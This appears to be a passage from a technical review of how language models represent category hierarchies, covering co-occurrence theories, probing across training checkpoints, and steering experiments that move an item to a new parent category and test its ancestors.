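Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any tree whose leaves are all at the same depth and whose branching points all have the same number of children, as long as association is positive and falls with distance. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, about 1.76*α* here, gives all the words the same sign, so it doesn't distinguish the branches. The eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues divide the tree from the top down.

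The effect is modest even in this noiseless example. The root split's eigenvalue is only 38% above *α*, the value all seven eigenvalues would have if each word were associated only with itself. The lower splits have eigenvalues of 0.92*α*, barely above the 0.88*α* of an eigenvector that contrasts "organism" with the most specific words. Random variation in real text could easily mix the two, so the theory predicts that the top of a tree will be easier to recover than the bottom.

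### Tests on word vectors and Gemma 2B

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 words, each matched to one WordNet meaning and to a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. They sampled up to 5,000 trees for each root word. Each tree has 15 words, and every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. For every tree, they compared the *k* strongest directions among the actual word vectors with the *k* directions predicted from the fitted curve. Their alignment score is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and averages *k*/15 for random directions.

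Both word2vec and Gemma's unembedding vectors scored well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors across the vocabulary. They also scored above a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law made little difference.

The result for Gemma is more informative because its vectors come from a separate model that learned from other text. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence matrix to which they had fitted the curve, rather than training a model. The number of sampled trees also overstates the evidence, since trees with the same root can share many words, and only 21 roots had enough descendants. With trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most still beat the stricter baseline.

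Shuffling all the words in a tree destroys every level at once, so vectors could beat this baseline even if they captured only the similarity between siblings at the bottom. A better test of the upper levels would keep each bottom pair together and move whole pairs to other parts of the tree, for example by putting two kinds of bird next to two kinds of flower.

When Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and a small Llama model single words as prompts, the match was also much weaker in the middle layers than for the unembedding vectors, though still above the baselines. This may be because the theory fits the unembedding layer best, or because isolated words are an unnatural input. Either way, the evidence for co-occurrence as an explanation is strongest at the model's output and doesn't yet extend to the representations that most studies cluster or probe.

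### Near-right angles without a language model

The most direct challenge to a functional explanation comes from Nava and Wyart, who tested Park and colleagues' prediction that a parent's concept vector is at right angles to the difference between child and parent. They calculated word vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied the same test, using separate 70% samples of the words for each category. The angles were again close to, but not exactly, 90 degrees, while randomly chosen parents gave clearly different angles. They conclude that this geometry need not be evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

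The conclusion is right, but the experiment is narrower than the phrase "co-occurrence model" suggests. The tree came from WordNet's distances between words, and only the two numbers in the curve came from Wikipedia. The experiment therefore shows that any vectors whose similarity falls with tree distance in this way will have nearly right angles. It doesn't show whether actual word counts, with their irregularities, produce the same angles, which could be tested on vectors from the full co-occurrence matrix.

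### Adding an invented hierarchy to the training data

All of this evidence relies on a taxonomy that was already in the text. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added their own instead. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a balanced tree with three levels of branching. Each branching point had two properties that all the entities below it shared. They wrote these facts as ordinary sentences, without naming any category. They then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open language models, on text in which these sentences made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

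Clustering the entities' representations recovered the tree only after this training, exactly in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and almost exactly in Pythia-160M. There are 315 balanced trees with eight labelled tips, so an exact match is unlikely to be chance. The failure to recover the tree before training also rules out the nonsense names as its source. Each published dendrogram comes from a single run, so they don't show how often the match is exact.

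Each training sequence in this experiment listed all the entities in random order, so entities from the same category didn't appear near each other more often than other entities did. Related entities shared properties instead, as in the table of animals and plants. So while pairwise co-occurrence is enough to produce a hierarchy, a model can also learn one from what a text says about things, even if their names don't occur together.

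Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the models generalized along the tree. They taught a model a new property of one entity, then measured the probability it assigned to the same property for the entity's closest relative. The model assigned the relative this property with higher probability than properties taught only for entities in other categories. The difference disappeared when they removed the shared properties from the training text. It also faded when they kept the properties but later stopped adding the invented sentences, so the models kept the structure only while the data supported it.

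This behaviour looks functional, but it doesn't require a mechanism for categories. In the linear network, a new property of item *i* extends to item *j* by

(*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / ‖*h*ᵢ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are their hidden representations. For the fully trained four-item network, a new fact about the canary extends to the salmon with a strength of 0.37 and to the oak with a strength of 0.14. The network extends facts along the tree simply because similar representations give similar outputs.

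How far the result applies to larger models and real categories is unclear. With the same added data, the advantage for related entities generally shrank as the models grew, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 to 7 billion in OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize each fact separately and so rely less on shared structure. The larger Pythia models did memorize the facts faster, which supports this explanation. Real categories are also much larger than eight noiseless entities, and they overlap and have exceptions.

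### When categories appear during training

If a language model inherits its categories as the linear theory describes, broad ones should appear at earlier checkpoints than narrow ones. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, through the training of Pythia-160M. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to identify a category's words from their unembedding vectors.

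The median accuracy rose from 0.50 before training, which is chance, to 0.87 at the end. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, all 35 categories were decodable, and each was decoded more accurately than random sets of words matched for properties such as frequency and length. For 33 of the categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. Spelling variants explain little of the result, because the final median was still 0.84 when He and colleagues kept all forms of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", on the same side of the split between training and test data.

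The study shows that training creates the categories very early, but the 35 categories form a flat list, so the study can't show whether broad distinctions come before finer ones. An analyst could test this on the same checkpoints by recording when "animal" separates from "plant" and when "bird" separates from "fish", using the same number of words, with similar frequencies, for both comparisons.

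Such a test should include the hidden states as well as the unembedding vectors. By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could tell from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A category that appears late in the unembedding vectors may similarly have existed earlier in the hidden states.

### Inherited and functional explanations

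The alignment test for coarse-to-fine directions in Gemma's unembedding vectors uses no clustering algorithm, so the directions are not an artifact of clustering. Models that do not need a taxonomy produce much the same directions, and adding a new taxonomy to the data creates a new tree. The simplest explanation is that the structure comes from the training data. The arrangement of a model's vectors is therefore not enough evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

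Nava and Wyart go further and write that this organization may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their results don't establish that function plays no part in driving it. They show that word statistics are enough to produce the geometry, but a language model's training could also favour that geometry because it makes prediction easier.

Park and colleagues could also reply that their argument does not depend on where the geometry came from. At the last layer, vectors with the right geometry would support the edits their theory describes even if they arose entirely from co-occurrence.

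The co-occurrence theory also covers only part of the hierarchy that a model might have. It leaves out ambiguous words, although a language model has to use context to distinguish a "bat" that is an animal from one that is sports equipment. Its exact results require regular trees, but some WordNet branches have dozens of children and others have one. When sibling branches differ in size or shape, the contributions no longer cancel exactly, so the theory becomes an approximation.

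Words for which co-occurrence and taxonomy disagree would be a good test of whether co-occurrence explains the hierarchy. Whales are mammals, but texts about whales probably mention fish and the sea more often than texts about most mammals do. If a model placed "whale" closer to "dog" than the co-occurrence counts predict, pairwise co-occurrence could not be the whole explanation. The position might still be inherited from sentences stating that whales are mammals, or from the properties that whales share with other mammals. To decide between an inherited and a functional explanation, researchers would have to change the representation and observe what the model does.

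## Testing whether the model uses the hierarchy

Researchers can test whether a model uses a hierarchy by changing its internal representation of an item and seeing how its answers change. If the model relies on the hierarchy, moving an item to a new parent should also change the model's answers about the higher levels the item belongs to.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe's success at predicting a property doesn't show that later layers use that property. Barez and colleagues add that the probe may have detected only something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech.

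*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors for ones from another input did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

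Interventions can mislead too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) discusses how an edit may leave some of the target information in place, or may change the output by damaging a correlated property. The second problem is serious for hierarchies. Every French city is also European, so an edit aimed at "France" can easily alter "Europe".

### What should change and what should stay

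Suppose a model places Paris in France, France in Western Europe and Western Europe in Europe. An experimenter edits only the country, then asks separately about the country, the region and the continent. If the answers follow the tree, they should be:

| New country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Western Europe (stays) | Europe (stays) |
| Spain | Southern Europe (changes) | Europe (stays) |
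| Japan | Eastern Asia (changes) | Asia (changes) |

Sakata and colleagues call these two requirements Change and Preserve. A test needs both, because doing nothing preserves every ancestor, and scrambling the representation can change them all. The edit also has to come before the last layer, because the effect of a last-layer edit would follow from the token vectors alone.

### Linear maps from child to parent

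Sakata and colleagues studied five domains (locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics) in two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only the items whose parent the model chose correctly in a multiple-choice question. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the model's state *s* at the last token of a child's name, such as "Tokyo", and its state *o* at the parent's name, "Japan", in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21 of 32.
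2. Approximate the computation between them by a linear map, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*. The map is the average of the model's own derivatives over eight examples.
3. Run the map backwards, using only its strongest directions, to turn the states for "Japan" into a direction *v* among the child representations. Average this over several examples and scale it to length 1.

To decode a parent, they choose the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the child's state. To move Paris from France to Germany, they change its state *h* at every layer:

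*h* ← *h* + *β*‖*h*‖(*v*(Germany) − *v*(France)).

For Llama 3.1 8B, *β* is 0.085. By default, each level of each domain has its own map.

They split the training and test data at the root of each tree. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on Asia and Africa. The WordNet probes of Orhan and colleagues lacked this held-out-branch control. But the control covers only the maps, because the vector for "Japan" still comes from examples of places in Japan.

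### Steering the direct parent

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains. Steering succeeds if the edit makes the new parent more probable than the old one.

| Directions | Decoding accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Child-to-parent maps | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random, same length | n/a | 0.0014 |

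The random baseline shows that the direction of the edit matters, not just its size. But the criterion for success is modest, since the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test where the old and new parents shared all their ancestors, the new parent ranked first among all the answer choices in 31% of cases, up from 1% before editing.

Sakata and colleagues also shuffled the parent labels of the test items, and decoding accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.8% across the four models. This control is weaker than it looks, because any accurate classifier would do badly on it, including one that treats the categories as a flat list. The shuffle gave every child a wrong parent, so a method that finds the right parent 75% of the time can match the shuffled label at most 25% of the time.

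For organisms in Qwen3 14B, steering worked in only 12% of cases, although decoding was accurate. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the categories it encodes, because an edit can also fail when its direction, strength or prompt is unsuitable. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with prompts of the form "X is a", even the crude directions from averaging steered this model on organisms in 54% of cases, compared with 15% before.

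*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) shows how vectors can miss information that a model has. Gangloff built a vector for each mathematical concept by averaging the model's states on texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts. For 12 parent–child pairs, he then added the parent's vector while a 7-billion-parameter model continued texts about the child. At two moderate strengths, the parent's name rose from 0.51 occurrences per 100 words to 0.69 and 0.73, but a second model that compared the texts did not rate them as more about the parent.

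These vectors contained information about how close two concepts were in the hierarchy, but not about which one included the other. A test of direction using the vectors was right for 54–59% of 520 pairs, which was not distinguishable from chance. The model did represent membership, but the standard method for constructing concept vectors didn't capture it. Linear probes on the same kind of model distinguished true statements from near misses, such as the claim that a particular non-abelian group is abelian. The probes' AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was about 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for one with 32 billion parameters.

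### Editing the parent and asking about its ancestors

In their last experiment, Sakata and colleagues edited only an item's direct parent and then asked about each level above it. The prompt included eight worked examples to show which level they were asking about. Change succeeds if the new label scores above the old one, and Preserve succeeds if the shared label ranks first among all the choices. In one complete success, they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and its region changed from Western Asia to Northern Africa and its continent from Asia to Africa.

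The next table covers edits like the one from France to Germany, where the old and new parents have the same grandparent. Each cell gives the proportion of items whose parent changed, then the proportion whose grandparent stayed the same.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.40 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
| Research topics | 0.15 / 0.76 | 0.08 / 0.80 | 0.14 / 0.87 | 0.11 / 0.85 |
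| People | 0.80 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
| Organizations | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 1.00 |
| Organisms | 0.98 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.76 |

When a move also changes the item's grandparent, as in a move from France to Spain, both answers should change. For these moves, each cell gives the share of items whose parent changed, then the share whose grandparent changed.

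| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.20 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.55 | 0.16 / 0.59 | 0.06 / 0.46 |
| Research topics | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| People | 0.12 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.71 | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.57 |
| Organizations | 0.07 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.11 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.11 |
| Organisms | 0.61 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.47 / 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.80 |

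Locations and research topics also have a third level. When Sakata and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B to move places to a country on another continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Without an edit, the Change score was at most 0.23 for every combination of model, domain and level, so the edits had an effect. Preserve scores without an edit ranged from 0.59 to 1.00.

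The best results are for organisms in Llama 3.1 8B. Sakata and colleagues scored each level separately, but their two scores give a minimum for how often both answers were right. In the first table, 0.85 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.81, so at least 81% of the 55 organisms got a new parent and kept their grandparent. For locations in the same model, the minimum is only 27%.

High Preserve scores are less impressive where edits often fail, because an edit that leaves "France" in place will usually leave "Europe" in place too. Across all domains in Llama 3.1 8B, edits failed on 2,635 of the 4,035 answers that should have changed, and in 86% of those failures the top answer stayed the same. A stricter Preserve score would count only the items whose parent had changed.

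The second table also contains evidence against a step-by-step hierarchy. In all 20 combinations of model and domain, the grandparent changed more often than the parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the grandparent changed for 20 of 28 people and the parent for 1. At least 19 people therefore ended up with mixed answers, as if the model still rated "soccer player" above "physicist" but now rated "scientist" above "athlete". If the model worked out the broad category from the narrow one, the broad answer should change only when the narrow one does. The edits seem to have acted on the broad category directly, although the questions had different answer choices and broad categories may be easier to shift.

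### What flat categories would produce

Suppose a model stores a country label and a continent label for each city, with no link between the two. If the labels are directions that add together, French places share the components *F* + *E* (France and Europe), German places share *G* + *E*, and Japanese places share *J* + *A*. An analyst who estimates country vectors from these places will include the continent in each one. The two edits are then:

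Germany − France = (*G* + *E*) − (*F* + *E*) = *G* − *F*

Japan − France = (*J* + *A*) − (*F* + *E*) = (*J* − *F*) + (*A* − *E*).

The first edit leaves the continent unchanged, and the second replaces Europe with Asia. Flat, correlated labels can therefore pass both the Change and Preserve tests even though the model never derives the continent from the country. They can also produce the mixed answers in the second table if the *A* − *E* part of an edit is strong enough to change one answer but the *J* − *F* part is too weak to change the other.

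Accurate decoding and successful steering of the direct parent don't require nesting either. The Change results do rule out one simple account, in which each edit carries information only about the direct parent and the model answers questions about other levels independently. They suggest that the vectors of related categories share a component. To show that the model uses the link between levels, an experiment would have to change an ancestor with an edit that contained no information about it.

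Editing every layer makes the results harder to interpret. A transformer's layers add to a running total, so 32 small edits can accumulate. When Sakata and colleagues restricted the edits in Llama 3.1 8B to some of its layers, steering success varied greatly:

| Layers edited | Steering success |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

The vectors describe states at layer 12, but they work mostly when added before that layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information may already have moved elsewhere by the later layers. If so, an early edit might make the state for "Paris" resemble that of a Japanese city. The model would then retrieve the country and the continent separately, as it would for Osaka. Editing every layer can't show whether the model determines the country first and uses it to find the continent.

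The edits also have side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied them to items in neither the old nor the new category, 21% of previously correct answers became wrong.

### Separate subspaces for each domain

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked better when each domain had its own map (accuracy 0.72, steering success 0.51) than when all five domains shared one (0.66 and 0.36). The default, a separate map for each level of each domain, did slightly better still, at 0.75 and 0.56. A map from one domain often decoded parents in another fairly well but steered them much less successfully, and for some pairs of domains steering almost never worked. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions that affect predictions lie in a different subspace for each domain. Decoding and steering both peaked when the researchers kept about 150 to 250 of the 4,096 dimensions. These findings are about where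 the model represents the categories, and would fit flat categories as well as nested ones.

They also argue that the subspaces have a similar internal organization. To compare domains with no items in common, they used persistent homology, which treats the concept vectors as points and records the distances at which the points join into groups or form loops. The average difference between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and nouns from four text collections.

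This comparison is weak evidence for a shared hierarchy. The record of joins is equivalent to the list of heights in a single-linkage dendrogram, without the names of the items that joined, so two very different trees can have the same record. The comparison is also uneven, because the domain vectors had gone through a linear map, averaging and scaling to length 1, while the nouns' vectors came directly from a layer of the model. A better baseline would put made-up categories of unrelated items through the same steps as the domain vectors.

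### When similarity and taxonomy disagree

Another way to test whether a model uses a hierarchy is to separate the hierarchy from similarity. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The word is invented, so the models can't have stored the answer. A penguin should inherit a property of birds and a bee should not, but on a similarity measure based on human judgements, "bird" is closer to "bee" (0.92) than to "penguin" (0.82).

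Researchers looked for a subspace that represents the judgement "B is a kind of A". Their method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions to copy from one question to another so that the answer switches as a taxonomy predicts. On a balanced set of questions, the best edits gave the predicted answer in 80–85% of cases. When similarity and taxonomy predicted opposite answers, the figure fell to 63–67%. When similarity was measured by word use instead, the figure fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%.

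Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle taxonomy and similarity. Some of the drop may come from mistakes the models make on such pairs even without an edit. But if the edits had carried only similarity, the models should have answered most of the conflicting pairs incorrectly, so taxonomy seems to contribute separately. The experiment tests only a single link, not a chain of categories. An earlier benchmark, *TAXI* (2024), took a related approach by editing a model's weights to move 164 subjects to new categories and checking whether their properties changed to match.

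### Changing the country without the continent

Several benchmarks use cities, countries and continents but ignore the hierarchy among them when scoring. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that a city's country entails its continent, but their scoring rewards an edit for changing one attribute and leaving all the others alone. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan and the model then correctly places Paris in Asia, the benchmark counts the new continent as an error. *SAEBench* (2025) and *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) apply similar tests to sparse autoencoders.

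In Llama2-7B, edits trained only to change one attribute of a city also tended to change its continent. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty for changing other attributes, the edits changed the continent much less. This seems to count against the model deriving the continent from the country, although training with the penalty could have found directions that write "Japan" and "Europe" at the same time, so that the second hides any effect of the first. Even with the penalty, country and language remained hard to separate. Neither contains the other, so attributes can change together without any hierarchy.

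*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, likewise treats the country, continent and language as three separate variables. In Llama 3.1, trained edits gave the predicted answer in 58%, 75% and 63% of cases respectively, averaged over layers. Swapping the whole vector did so in 47%, 53% and 47%. The flat model therefore partly succeeds, but the benchmark doesn't compare it with a model in which the country determines the continent.

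### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Combining the existing methods could give a more decisive test. The experimenter would start with cities whose country and continent the model identifies correctly, estimate the direction from France to Japan, and remove every component that carries information about the continent. They would find those components using other countries, then check that no new probe could predict the continent from what remained. They would apply the edit to one layer at a time and count only cities that the model then assigned to a different country.

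A second version would break the usual correlation. The prompt would state that, in a fictional world, Japan is in Africa. The experimenter would first confirm that the unedited model then places Tokyo in Africa, and would then move Paris to Japan with the full edit. The two explanations predict different continents for Paris:

| Edit | The model derives the continent from the country | Separate, correlated labels |
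|---|---|---|
| France to Japan, full direction | Asia | Asia |
| France to Japan, continent removed | Asia | Europe |
| France to Japan, full direction, with Japan in Africa | Africa | Asia |

Only the test in the first row resembles those that Sakata and colleagues ran, and it can't distinguish between the explanations. The second row tests the link the model learned in training. The third tests only whether the model can use a link stated in the prompt, but it doesn't require removing the continent completely.

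Both versions need a control attribute that correlates with the country but isn't a level above it, such as the language. If the language followed the country as reliably as the continent did, the result would show that the model connects related facts, but not that it treats categories as a hierarchy. The experimenter should also repeat the test with three or more levels and report how often the model answers correctly at every level for the same item.
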